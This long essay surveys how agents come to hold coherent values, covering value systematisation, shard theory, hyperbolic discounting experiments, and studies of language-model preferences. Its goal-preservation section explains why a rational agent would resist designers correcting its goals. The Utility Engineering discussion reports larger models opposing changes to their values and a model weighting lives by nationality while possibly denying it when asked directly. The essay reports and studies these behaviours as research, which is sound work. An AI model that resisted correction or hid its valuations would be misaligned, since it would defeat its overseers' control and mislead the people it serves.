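A new concept sometimes covers many old ones. In science, general relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as traits that helped animals reproduce. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a similar process for values, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as instances of a simpler, broader value. For example, someone with many separate worries about damage to nature may become an environmentalist.

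A scientist looking for a simpler theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data to fit, so Ngo thinks simplicity competes instead with conservatism, the wish to preserve existing values and goals. His clearest example of systematisation is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. It appeals mostly to people who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism. In some other areas, such as taste in food, people hardly systematise at all.

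Systematisation can unify subagents that want instances of the same thing. Suppose we describe the donor as a unanimity committee with one member that wants to protect river species and another that wants to protect woodland species. A project to flood part of a wood would save ten river species and lose four woodland ones, so the woodland member vetoes it. If the donor comes to see both aims as ways of preventing extinctions, neither member objects to the project, because it saves six species overall.

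A contract between the members could also have allowed the project, but only if the woodland member expected to gain from a later one. The shared value makes the project worthwhile even if no other follows. It also provides the exchange rate needed to add up utilities, since a river species now counts as much as a woodland species.

The same change can override a value that the general value captures poorly. Suppose the donor also loved an ancient oak wood for its age and quiet, though only two endangered species live there. If she now judges outcomes by how many species survive, she will see felling the wood to save three kinds of frog as an improvement. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

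An agent under pressure to be simple may also drop values that don't fit. Ngo points out that once a general value has absorbed most of the others, the leftover values make up a large share of the remaining complexity. He also describes the opposite process, value concretisation, in which a broad value narrows. For example, a system that learned to acquire resources might end up wanting only money if money was the only resource in its later training.

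### Whether an agent has a reason to systematise

A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why anybody would systematize their values. If you care about X, Y and Z, and discover that W produces all three, the commenter argued, W is a useful shortcut for planning. But you would still check occasionally that pursuing W was getting you X, Y and Z, and you would have no reason to start wanting W for itself.

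He proposed a simpler explanation, in which people think about the world at several levels, such as individuals, groups and countries, and translate their values upwards to save effort. The value of a state of the economy, for instance, is the average value of the lives that people would probably lead in it, which is the same calculation as de Blanc's. Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob may therefore work to improve the whole economy, but only for their benefit. On this view, people come to value the economy for its own sake only because they forget why they started trying to improve it.

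Ngo answered that a higher-level concept often changes the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had some idea that organisms were well suited to their surroundings, but it was mixed up with theology. Darwin's theory showed that the old idea was too vague. Moral rules can be similarly vague about what counts as lying, or about what to do when two of them conflict. An agent that notices this has a reason to revise them, since it can't keep following a rule that doesn't specify what to do.

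The commenter replied with the example of a gear. Learning what the gear does in a large machine doesn't change the laws by which it turns, so someone who wanted it to turn once a minute can still want that. Each seems right about his own examples. If the old concept still describes something accurately, an agent can keep the old value and use the general one as a shortcut. But if it has broken down, as the donor's idea of a fish did, there is no old value to return to without some further decision.

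Even then, the agent doesn't need a general principle. Another commenter suggested that it could settle each conflict by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, keeping a promise comes before telling the truth". As chess players improve, their rules become more detailed and include more exceptions. An agent that learned this way could become very consistent in the situations it had met, while its values became more complicated.

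### Shard theory

A general value can only unify specific values that already exist. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain where such values come from in humans. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) uses friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, a person's reward system activates and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come up more easily in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on decisions a shard. A shard is active only in some contexts, so the friendship shard may affect decisions a lot at a party and hardly at all when filing a tax return.

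At first, a shard only prompts familiar actions. A child who has enjoyed juice reaches for the glass in front of her. As she learns more about the house, the same shard can favour a plan to walk to the kitchen for juice. Her shards influence her plans, but she makes those plans with a single model of the world that all her shards share.

For this reason, the theory's developers caution against treating shards as full subagents. One of them, who said he felt relatively ignorant about advanced shards, guessed that even the most advanced ones don't have private world models that they can consult separately from the rest. He didn't want readers to imagine a group of little people in the head. A commenter thought shards might be more separate than that, because people who are upset remember upsetting things more easily. If different moods bring up different memories, the shards active in each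 mood may in effect use different models.

If shards do share their concepts, a new concept can affect many of them at once without any negotiation. When the child learns that juice, honey and ripe fruit are all sweet, the shards formed by each food might start to respond to sweetness in general and so act together. Ngo broadly agrees with shard theory but thinks its supporters pay too little attention to this kind of change. In his view, systematisation could create coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power.

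### New concepts can create new conflicts

Revision doesn't always make an agent more coherent. Before the heating agent learned about the three temperatures, it had complete preferences. Afterwards it has two readings of "warm", which rank the high and medium temperatures in opposite order. If it acts only when both readings give the same ranking, it behaves like a committee of two members that requires unanimity, and it can't rank those two temperatures.

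The agent could choose between the temperatures by weighting the readings. It would choose the high temperature if the thermostat light had more than about 56% of the weight, and the medium temperature if the light had less. But the agent would also have to decide on the weights, which neither the old goal nor the new facts determine.

The same thing can happen to people. Someone who wants to make "natural" choices may learn enough about chemistry and farming to see that she wanted several things that often conflict, such as few additives, little pollution and traditional methods. She then understands her values better but finds it harder to act on them.

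People can also appear more coherent than they are. In the discussion of Ngo's post, one participant doubted that many self-described utilitarians have only one value. They reminded him more of people whose verbal part has adopted a theory and is fighting their other parts, sometimes by suppressing them. If he is right, they have changed how they describe their values more than the values themselves.

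### Resistance to goal change

An agent that can choose whether to change its goals may refuse. Omohundro argued that a system will usually protect its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true.

In one thought experiment, a chess program gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum value of 1. It wins half its games now but would win only a tenth after the change, because winning would no longer increase its utility. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future.

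| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee that it will play worse? | Value of staying the same | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident, and the realistic agent refuses. Formally, the realistic agent maximises the expected value of

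u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

Here u is the agent's original utility function, hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The expectation accounts for how the agent would act after each possible change to itself.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will only make changes to itself that are harmless by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a similar theorem, but assumed that the agent changes itself only if it strictly gains. The newer proof holds however the agent breaks ties. Neither result rules out the chess program tampering with the board so that it appears to win.

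A realistic agent that valued honesty for its own sake would refuse to become a utilitarian who lies when it is useful. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its goals. If its goals were supposed to change as it learned more about what people want, it would try to modify itself so that this learning no longer changed them.

This is a good argument against voluntary reversals, but it has less force against restated preferences. The theorem assumes a utility function that already assigns a number to every possible history, so the agent never has an ontological crisis. The donor can't judge her new idea of a fish by her old goal until she has decided what the old goal meant. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect it. Few people who take up moral philosophy can predict what they will value afterwards, which puts them closer to the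 ignorant agent. An agent may also have no reason to protect its gaps, as Thornley conceded.

An agent may not get to choose whether its values are systematised. Ngo thinks training could do this to a neural network by adjusting its weights, even if the network didn't want or notice the change.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the revision

An agent that has to restate its values could choose the simplest version that keeps most of them, but there may be several. The donor could count the species she saves, the individual animals, or the square kilometres of wild land. These measures are about equally simple, but they lead to different choices between saving three kinds of frog with 2,000 animals between them and saving one kind of bat with 50,000.

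Which value is simplest also depends on the concepts the agent already has. Wanting to do God's will is a simple goal for a believer, but it makes little sense for someone whose picture of the world contains no god. Ngo adds that a simple value may require complicated planning, such as calculating how an action affects total welfare, so it is unclear whether adopting one makes the agent simpler overall. He thinks the question needs a more sophisticated notion of simplicity.

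Simpler values can also leave out things that mattered. The philosophy paper *Value Capture* examines what happens when people adopt an institution's metrics as their own values. Their values become clear, coherent and shared with other people. But institutions need measures that are easy to collect and record on a large scale, so the new values leave out much that was subtle or changeable in the old ones. If the donor adopted a charity's score for each project, her choices would be perfectly consistent, but they might give no weight to the oak wood.

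In 2024, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued more broadly that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. Many writers on AI accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Its strong form adds that pursuing a particular goal intelligently is no harder than the goal itself makes it. Taylor rejects this strong form, as well as the opposite view that all goals converge as intelligence increases.

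One of Taylor's arguments is that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate a utility function from an old ontology to a new one. A perfect translation would preserve the structure of the old ontology and only add detail. Major changes in physics didn't preserve that structure, so translating across them distorts the old concepts. One could look for the translation with the least distortion, but Taylor thinks that choosing how to measure distortion would itself be more like a preference than a matter of rationality.

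Another argument is that observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose a farmer thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Rice is worth 6 to him if it rains, wheat is worth 4 if it's sunny, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Rice averages 3 and wheat 2, so he plants rice. A second farmer thinks rain is twice as likely as sun but cares half as much about any harvest in a rainy year. For him, rice averages 2 and wheat about 1.33. The ratio is the same, and the two farmers would make the same choice between any crops. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, Taylor doubts that it leaves values unchanged.

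She considers this argument weaker than some of her others, because some of an agent's beliefs might also stay fixed as it learns. She thinks the logical inductor, the market of traders who bet on mathematical statements, is a better model. Its prices for statements that nobody can prove or refute may settle at different values, but they still shift over time to become consistent with one another. If one of its symbols stood for utility, the prices of statements about that symbol would shift in the same way. So the logical inductor doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that change with learning and values that stay fixed.

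Taylor's arguments mostly concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, so they don't refute the weaker claim that an intelligent agent with any given goal is possible. Critics also complained that the thesis is of little use unless it specifies how far values move. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are almost aligned, about three degrees apart, but she admits it is unclear what question that number answers. Another commenter thought that the failure to find a good translation between ontologies so far was very weak evidence that none exists. He suggested that a general method for moving from any ontology to another might solve many ethical problems at once.

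## Evidence from people and organisms

People's preferences can change just because a reward comes closer, even if they learn nothing new. Someone who decides on Friday to start a diet on Monday may order cake when Monday comes. The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of the will on such reversals in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He describes a person as successive selves whose interests partly conflict, and willpower as a bargain among them. Unlike most accounts of inner bargaining, Ainslie's makes a prediction that researchers have tested on people and rats.

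### How successive selves can bargain

Ainslie argues that people and animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of a reward, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the individual discounts. Suppose Felix, whose k is 0.2 a day, can have $60 now or $100 in five days. The $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 5) = $50 to him now, so he takes the $60. Ten days earlier he would have chosen the $100, because the $60 was then worth $20 to him and the $100 was worth $25. His preference reverses two and a half days before the $60 is due. A trader could exploit this by charging him a dollar to switch to the larger reward well in advance, and another dollar to switch back when the $60 is due.

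The reversal depends on the shape of the curve. Under exponential discounting, which economists often assume, a reward loses the same share of its value with each day of delay. If Felix discounted by 10% a day, the $100 would be worth about $59 to him when the $60 was available. He would slightly prefer the $60 then and at any earlier date, so he would be impatient but would never change his mind.

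Now suppose Felix, with his hyperbolic curve, faces the same choice every ten days and makes the next four choices at once. The table shows what each reward is worth to him today.

| When the choice comes up | Value of the $60 | Value of the $100 five days later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| In 10 days | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| In 20 days | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| In 30 days | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| All four | 100.6 | 104.2 |

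Felix prefers the smaller reward only on today's occasion. On the other three he already prefers the larger one, and together these outweigh today's temptation. In a bundle of three, the smaller rewards would still be worth slightly more, 92 to 91.7. With exponential discounting, no bundle would help, because the larger reward would be worth less than the smaller one by the same ratio in every row.

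Usually nobody makes Felix decide four choices at once. But he can get the same effect from a personal rule, such as always waiting for the $100, if he treats today's choice as a precedent. If he expects that taking the $60 today means he will take it on later occasions too, giving in would also lose him the later rewards. He therefore has a reason to wait, even with no court or outside partner to enforce the bargain.

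A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies this to the writer John Cheever. In the morning he plans a productive evening, but in the afternoon he would rather drink. He can get through those hours and carry out his plan only if he sees more at stake than one evening.

The rule is fragile because Felix would do best by making an exception. If he could take the $60 today and still count on waiting every other time, he would value the result at 60 + 54.2 = 114.2. Each later self will face the same temptation, so their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though a later self can't punish an earlier one, only stop cooperating. The temptation also gives Felix a motive to look for excuses, such as a birthday, that let him take the money without setting a precedent.

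How much damage a lapse does depends on what Felix concludes from it. Suppose he is sure that giving in today means giving in every time. If he waits today, there is a probability q that he will wait on all three later occasions, and otherwise he will give in on all three. Waiting is then worth

50 + 54.2q + 40.6(1 − q),

which is more than 100.6 only if q is above about 74%. If a lapse lowers Felix's confidence from 90% to 60%, the rule is no longer worth keeping. He gives in again, and this confirms his doubts. The rewards and his discount rate haven't changed.

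Ainslie accepts this consequence in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*. He writes that self-prediction can produce binding contracts over time without a separate faculty of will or incompatible goals among brain centres, but that one then can't predict a unique preference from a person's incentives. With the same incentives, Felix could be reliably patient or reliably impatient. This limits the theory as an account of unity, because bargaining makes consistent behaviour possible but not inevitable.

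The parties to the bargain also differ from the members of a committee because they are one person at different times and never meet. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of the book, Ainslie concedes that people experience themselves as basically unitary, and that if bundling choices is central to forming intentions, it has had remarkably little recognition.

### Experiments on bundled choices

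The simplest test is to let one choice determine several rewards. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) let eight rats choose between two levers. One immediately delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution, depending on the session, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press produced the chosen reward once in half of the 72 sessions, and three times, six seconds apart, in the other half.

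The rats waited more often when the rewards came in threes. The difference was largest when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, where they had no overwhelming preference either way. It was statistically significant in both halves of the experiment (p < 0.001 and p = 0.03). Since one press determined all three deliveries, the rats didn't have to keep a rule or predict their own behaviour. The result supports the arithmetic in Felix's table, but it doesn't show that rats bargain with their future selves.

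Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) came closer to testing a personal rule. They gave college students a series of weekly choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (Scholten, Scheres and colleagues, 2019) describes the study's three conditions. Some participants chose freely each time. Others did too, but the experimenters suggested at the start that their first choice would usually predict the later ones. A third group had to make the first choice for the whole series. This forced bundling made the students more patient. The suggestion alone had a significant effect when the reward was food, but its effect was not significant for money.

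In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2011) used the same three conditions with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. Each made four decisions two weeks apart and received the money they chose. Smokers chose the larger rewards more often when the experimenters suggested or forced bundling, and the effect grew as they gained experience. Non-smokers showed neither pattern. The researchers had expected bundling to help non-smokers less because they thought people without a tendency to addiction already see their choices as a series. The result fits Ainslie's theory, but there were only about ten smokers in each condition.

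A weakness of these experiments is that three rewards are worth more than one. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so they might be responding to the total amount at stake. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, kept the totals constant. They asked 252 people recruited online to choose between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, with the money paid in one, three or nine instalments. To measure patience, they adjusted the delay before the first payment of the larger sum, which was also the gap between instalments, until a participant found the two options about equally good.

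| Number of instalments | Average delay people accepted | Delay the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | (used to estimate k) |
| 3 | 443 days | about 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 650 days |

The predictions follow from the first row and the hyperbolic formula. They don't differ significantly from what people did, but people varied too much for Stein and Madden to establish that the two agree. The money was also hypothetical. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran a similar study of 302 smokers, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, and found that bundling made people give more weight to both delayed losses and delayed gains, with a stronger effect for losses.

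Scholten and colleagues counted four bundling experiments with people. Three had the expected result, but in the fourth, participants were more patient about a single large reward than about a series of them.

A more serious challenge comes from *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* (Khan and Dhar, 2007), which found that thinking about future choices made students give in to temptation more. Khan and Dhar offered 80 students a free film rental and asked them to choose between highbrow films, such as *Schindler's List*, and lowbrow ones, such as *Dumb & Dumber*. A lowbrow film was the choice of 57.5% of those who expected to choose only once, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again the following week.

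Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people who expect another chance believe they will be virtuous next time, and so feel less guilty now. A separate experiment found that people were too optimistic when predicting their later choices. Another found that changing people's beliefs about the later choice changed what they chose now.

This result is compatible with Ainslie's theory, but it shows how much the theory depends on people seeing today's choice as a precedent. The students behaved like Felix when he thinks he can take the $60 today and wait every time after that, which is the best outcome by his present values. Just reminding someone that the choice will recur may therefore be worse than saying nothing. Bundling helps only if the person believes they will repeat today's decision, or loses the freedom to decide differently later.

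The experiments support the claim that people and rats value a series of rewards roughly by adding up the discounted value of each, and that this can reverse a choice. They don't show how many agents are involved. A single system that discounts hyperbolically and adds correctly would produce the same results in the forced conditions. Even the results in the suggested condition could be explained by a person revising predictions about their own behaviour.

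### Inner parts in therapy and cognitive science

Other writers hold that the parts of a person exist at the same time. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, begins with the ordinary view that a person has beliefs and goals and acts on them. Sotala calls this view a leaky abstraction, a programming term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to matter. Sotala tries to describe the brain as subsystems that communicate partly through a "global workspace". In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many subsystems at once.

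He discusses Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that Richard Schwartz developed from family therapy. It distinguishes three roles for the parts of a person. Exiles carry painful memories, managers arrange the person's life so that nothing sets those memories off, and firefighters react when something does, for example by drinking. The therapist helps the parts reach agreements.

*Book Review: The Others Within Us*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a therapist asking a client to look for the part of themselves that is sabotaging a relationship. The client finds a snake called Sabby, who explains that she has been preventing another heartbreak. The client is supposed to discover Sabby rather than invent her, and to find out whether she accepts a bargain rather than decide for her. If this accurately describes what happens in the mind, it is the closest human counterpart to the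 contracts between David and John over pizza.

Schwartz says that he didn't derive the model from an earlier theory, and that what his clients told him contradicted much of what he had believed. This is a reason to take their reports seriously as descriptions of experience. They are weaker evidence about mechanism, because a client told to look for a part already knows what kind of thing to find. The therapy could also work for other reasons. Someone who talks to Sabby may calm down enough to notice that she still expects every partner to leave, and this may be enough to help her.

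Critics of multi-agent models object that the mind's components are not very agent-like. They agree that the brain has different systems with different abilities, but they say that calling each one an agent adds little to the explanation and that the idea has been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Sabby may instead be a stored prediction that closeness leads to pain. Such a prediction affects what the client does, but it has no goals and doesn't look for ways to achieve them.

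Blocking the usual behaviour wouldn't show whether a part of the client has plans of its own. If the client stops cancelling dates and starts picking quarrels instead, such a part may have found a new way to reach its goal, but a person with a single planning system and a strong fear of closeness would do the same. The developers of shard theory had a similar reason for caution, since they thought a person's shards probably share one model of the world.

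*Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a stricter criterion that Ngo suggested in conversation. A part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its position in the wider world. Sabby would pass if she timed her interventions, considered what the other parts were likely to do, and kept agreements only while they served her. Clients often describe their parts this way, but their descriptions don't show whether a separate process in the brain has these abilities or whether the whole person supplies them when speaking for the part.

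*Notes on Compositional Agency* also describes the biologist Michael Levin's view that all intelligence is collective. In the notes' interpretation, there is no sharp line between agents and other things, so each agent consists of slightly less intelligent parts. On this view it doesn't matter much that Sabby falls short of being a person. But the claim then no longer implies that the parts can bargain, because they may be far too simple to make or keep an agreement.

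### How cells became organisms

Cells can form a unified organism without agreeing to. The distant ancestors of an animal's cells lived and reproduced on their own, but most cells in an animal's body now leave no descendants outside it. Biologists explain this mainly by shared descent, selection on whole groups, and mechanisms that stop individual cells from competing.

Shared descent matters because a gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other cells. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

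r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, b is the benefit to the recipients, and r is their relatedness to the helper. Suppose a cell gives up one descendant so that its neighbours can have three more. If the whole group grew from one cell, r is 1 and the gene spreads. If the group came together from ten unrelated lineages in equal numbers, r is about 0.1. The weighted benefit is then only 0.3, and the gene dies out.

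Most animals start each generation as a single fertilised egg, which restores this close relatedness. A mutant cell that multiplies at the expense of its neighbours can still spread within one body, as cancer does, but it normally dies when the body does. If the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring carries it, and a body made entirely of such cells is likely to fail. Policing also protects the body. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't. Honeybee workers also police one another, by eating eggs that other workers have laid.

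Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors expected agents made of similar subagents to be more coherent because similar reasoners can count on each other to make the same decision. Closely related cells get a comparable benefit without reasoning.

Researchers have watched the first steps towards such a group in the laboratory. William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they used the yeast that sank fastest in a tube to start the next culture. This favoured clusters, which sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, clusters shaped like snowflakes had taken over all ten populations.

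A snowflake yeast cluster forms when daughter cells stay attached after the mother cell divides, so its cells are close relatives from the beginning. When the cluster gets too large, a piece breaks off and grows into a new cluster. Selection can then act on clusters as well as on cells. In some of the larger clusters, more cells died early. Ratcliff and colleagues interpreted this as a simple division of labour, in which the dead cells act as break points and let the cluster produce more offspring.

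Ozan Bozdag and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, continued the selection for 600 rounds. In populations that grew without using oxygen, the clusters became about 20,000 times larger, big enough to see with the naked eye, and about 10,000 times tougher. Their cells had grown longer, and their branches were so entangled that a cluster held together even when many bonds between cells broke. Under the same selection for size, clusters that had to compete for scarce oxygen became only about six times larger.

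These experiments show that selection on groups can quickly produce larger units that reproduce as wholes. They are a poor model of how conflicting preferences become one set, because there was little conflict among the yeast cells. The cells in a snowflake are almost genetically identical, and selection changed the population by replacing the cells that didn't form clusters. The experiments don't show how Ana, Ben and Carla, who want their company in different cities and will still want that after the meeting, could reach a compromise.

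The parts of a mind may not meet the conditions for this process either. Selection needs parts or groups that reproduce, vary and pass on their differences. People do, and so do companies in a looser sense, but a person's motives don't clearly produce offspring that compete with those of other motives. Evolution could still have shaped the human brain to limit conflict among its systems, just as it shaped bodies to limit conflict among cells. That would explain why people are as unified as they are, even if their motives never bargain with each other. But it wouldn't remove conflicts like Felix's, which come from how he values time.

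Having a unified body also does not imply having a complete ranking of options. The yeast experiments measured size, toughness and survival, but did not test how snowflake yeast choose between options. A group can also act as one because its members have very little to agree on. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that human groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complicated values, so they settle on the simplest common aim, keeping the group going. The evidence is a few suggestive cases, such as communist states that soon turned to nationalism. If the conjecture is right, we can infer little about what the members of a large group want from the fact that it acts as one.

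## What tests of AI systems show about coherent goals

Researchers can test an AI system in ways that would be impossible with a person. They can ask it the same question thousands of times without it remembering, change its training, and read the numbers inside it. The results can seem to conflict, partly because the tests measure three different things:

- *Consistent stated preferences.* When someone asks the system what it prefers, its answers fit together.
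- *Consistent behaviour.* The system keeps working towards the same goal throughout a long task, and does so again if it repeats the task.
- *A unified mechanism.* One process inside the system weighs the options and controls what it does.

A system can have one of these without the others. A travel assistant might always say it prefers the cheapest flight but book a different flight each time it handles the same request. A chess engine works towards checkmate for a whole game without stating any preferences. Chang and colleagues' economy of bidding agents learned to act as one system, although the agents bid separately. Felix changes his mind as the $60 comes closer, but he may still have a single mechanism that discounts hyperbolically.

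### What language models say they prefer

The largest of these studies of stated preferences, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers showed language models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

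The tests covered 18 open models, from families such as Llama and Qwen, and five proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All date from 2024 or earlier.

The answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² instead of a single number. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

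P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the answers also predict the rest, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

The fit improved steadily with the models' capability, measured by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models also chose more decisively. Among the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% when each choice is made by coin toss.

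These models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The utility of a lottery, estimated from a model's choices, moved closer to the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. This is a stronger condition than having a consistent ranking, since an agent can rank sure outcomes consistently and still violate the independence axiom.

The fitted utilities also predicted some of the models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

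Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Their results are good evidence that the models answer consistently, but they don't show that exploitation or bargaining produced the consistency, since nobody in the experiment offered the models a money pump. The researchers also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the models may have got much of their consistency from the people who wrote that text.

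The same study found a possible inconsistency over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums one to sixty months later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Felix discounts in the same way. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o would reverse its choice, as he does, if both sums were far away, because one was always available immediately.

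The researchers also asked models about futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of strong preferences, as Omohundro's argument about goal protection would predict. The models were again only answering questions, and the researchers say the results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### What a forced choice can hide

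A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no option for indifference. For some pairs of outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and the utilities then fit the other answers much better.

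But a model with a preferential gap could answer in the same way. The woman choosing between Lisbon and her sister's town would also have to name one of them. The researchers' measures of completeness record how confidently and consistently a model chooses, so they don't distinguish a gap from indifference. To do that, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and ask again.

Good predictions don't rule out a gap either, because the formula can treat it as noise. Suppose a model always prefers Lisbon with a rise of $5,000 to Lisbon without it, but chooses at random between either of these and the town. The formula can nearly reproduce this:

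| Option | Average utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0 | 0.02 |
| Lisbon plus $5,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| The town | 0 | 25 |

With these numbers, the model chooses the better Lisbon job over the ordinary one 99% of the time, but over the town job only 54% of the time. The preferential gap looks like uncertainty about how good the town job is. This explanation fails if the model also reliably prefers the town job with a rise to the same job without one. With such a large variance, that choice would look random too, unless the rise added so much utility that the town job beat Lisbon. A researcher could therefore detect a preferential gap by improving each option in turn.

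Consistent answers may also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, adding typos, relabelling the options and putting long passages about software before the questions. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions.

Many individual choices can change even when the correlation is strong. If utilities follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.9 between two wordings, roughly one pair in seven will change order. Most of these pairs will have similar utilities, so a small change is enough to reverse their order.

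Some changes to the question affect the answer more, such as asking about a value directly instead of inferring it from choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that, when asked directly, it may deny valuing people from one country above those from another. It isn't clear which answer reflects its real preference. The indirect questions may reveal a value that the model has learned not to admit, or they may produce a pattern that doesn't influence anything else it does.

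### Errors on longer tasks

A one-word answer gives a model little opportunity to lose track of its goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer work by repeating each task at least 30 times and splitting the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic error that remains in the model's average result. Variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

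For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed. Here is how the measure would work for three agents facing two tests:

| Agent | How often it passes each test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Unreliable on both | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
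| Nearly reliable on both | 90% and 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The nearly reliable agent is the best of the three, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few remaining failures are unpredictable. A rise in this measure therefore doesn't mean a system pursues its goal less consistently overall.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

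Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate on average. This is the study's strongest evidence, because neither difficulty nor a difference in accuracy can explain it.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy.

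The researchers found a clearer trend in an artificial task, where they trained networks of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks came closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

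This is compatible with the finding that stated preferences become more coherent as systems become more capable, because even very consistent individual choices can produce inconsistent results on a long task if the system doesn't correct its errors. For example, a system that has a 99% chance of making the right choice at each step, and never recovers from a mistake, will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

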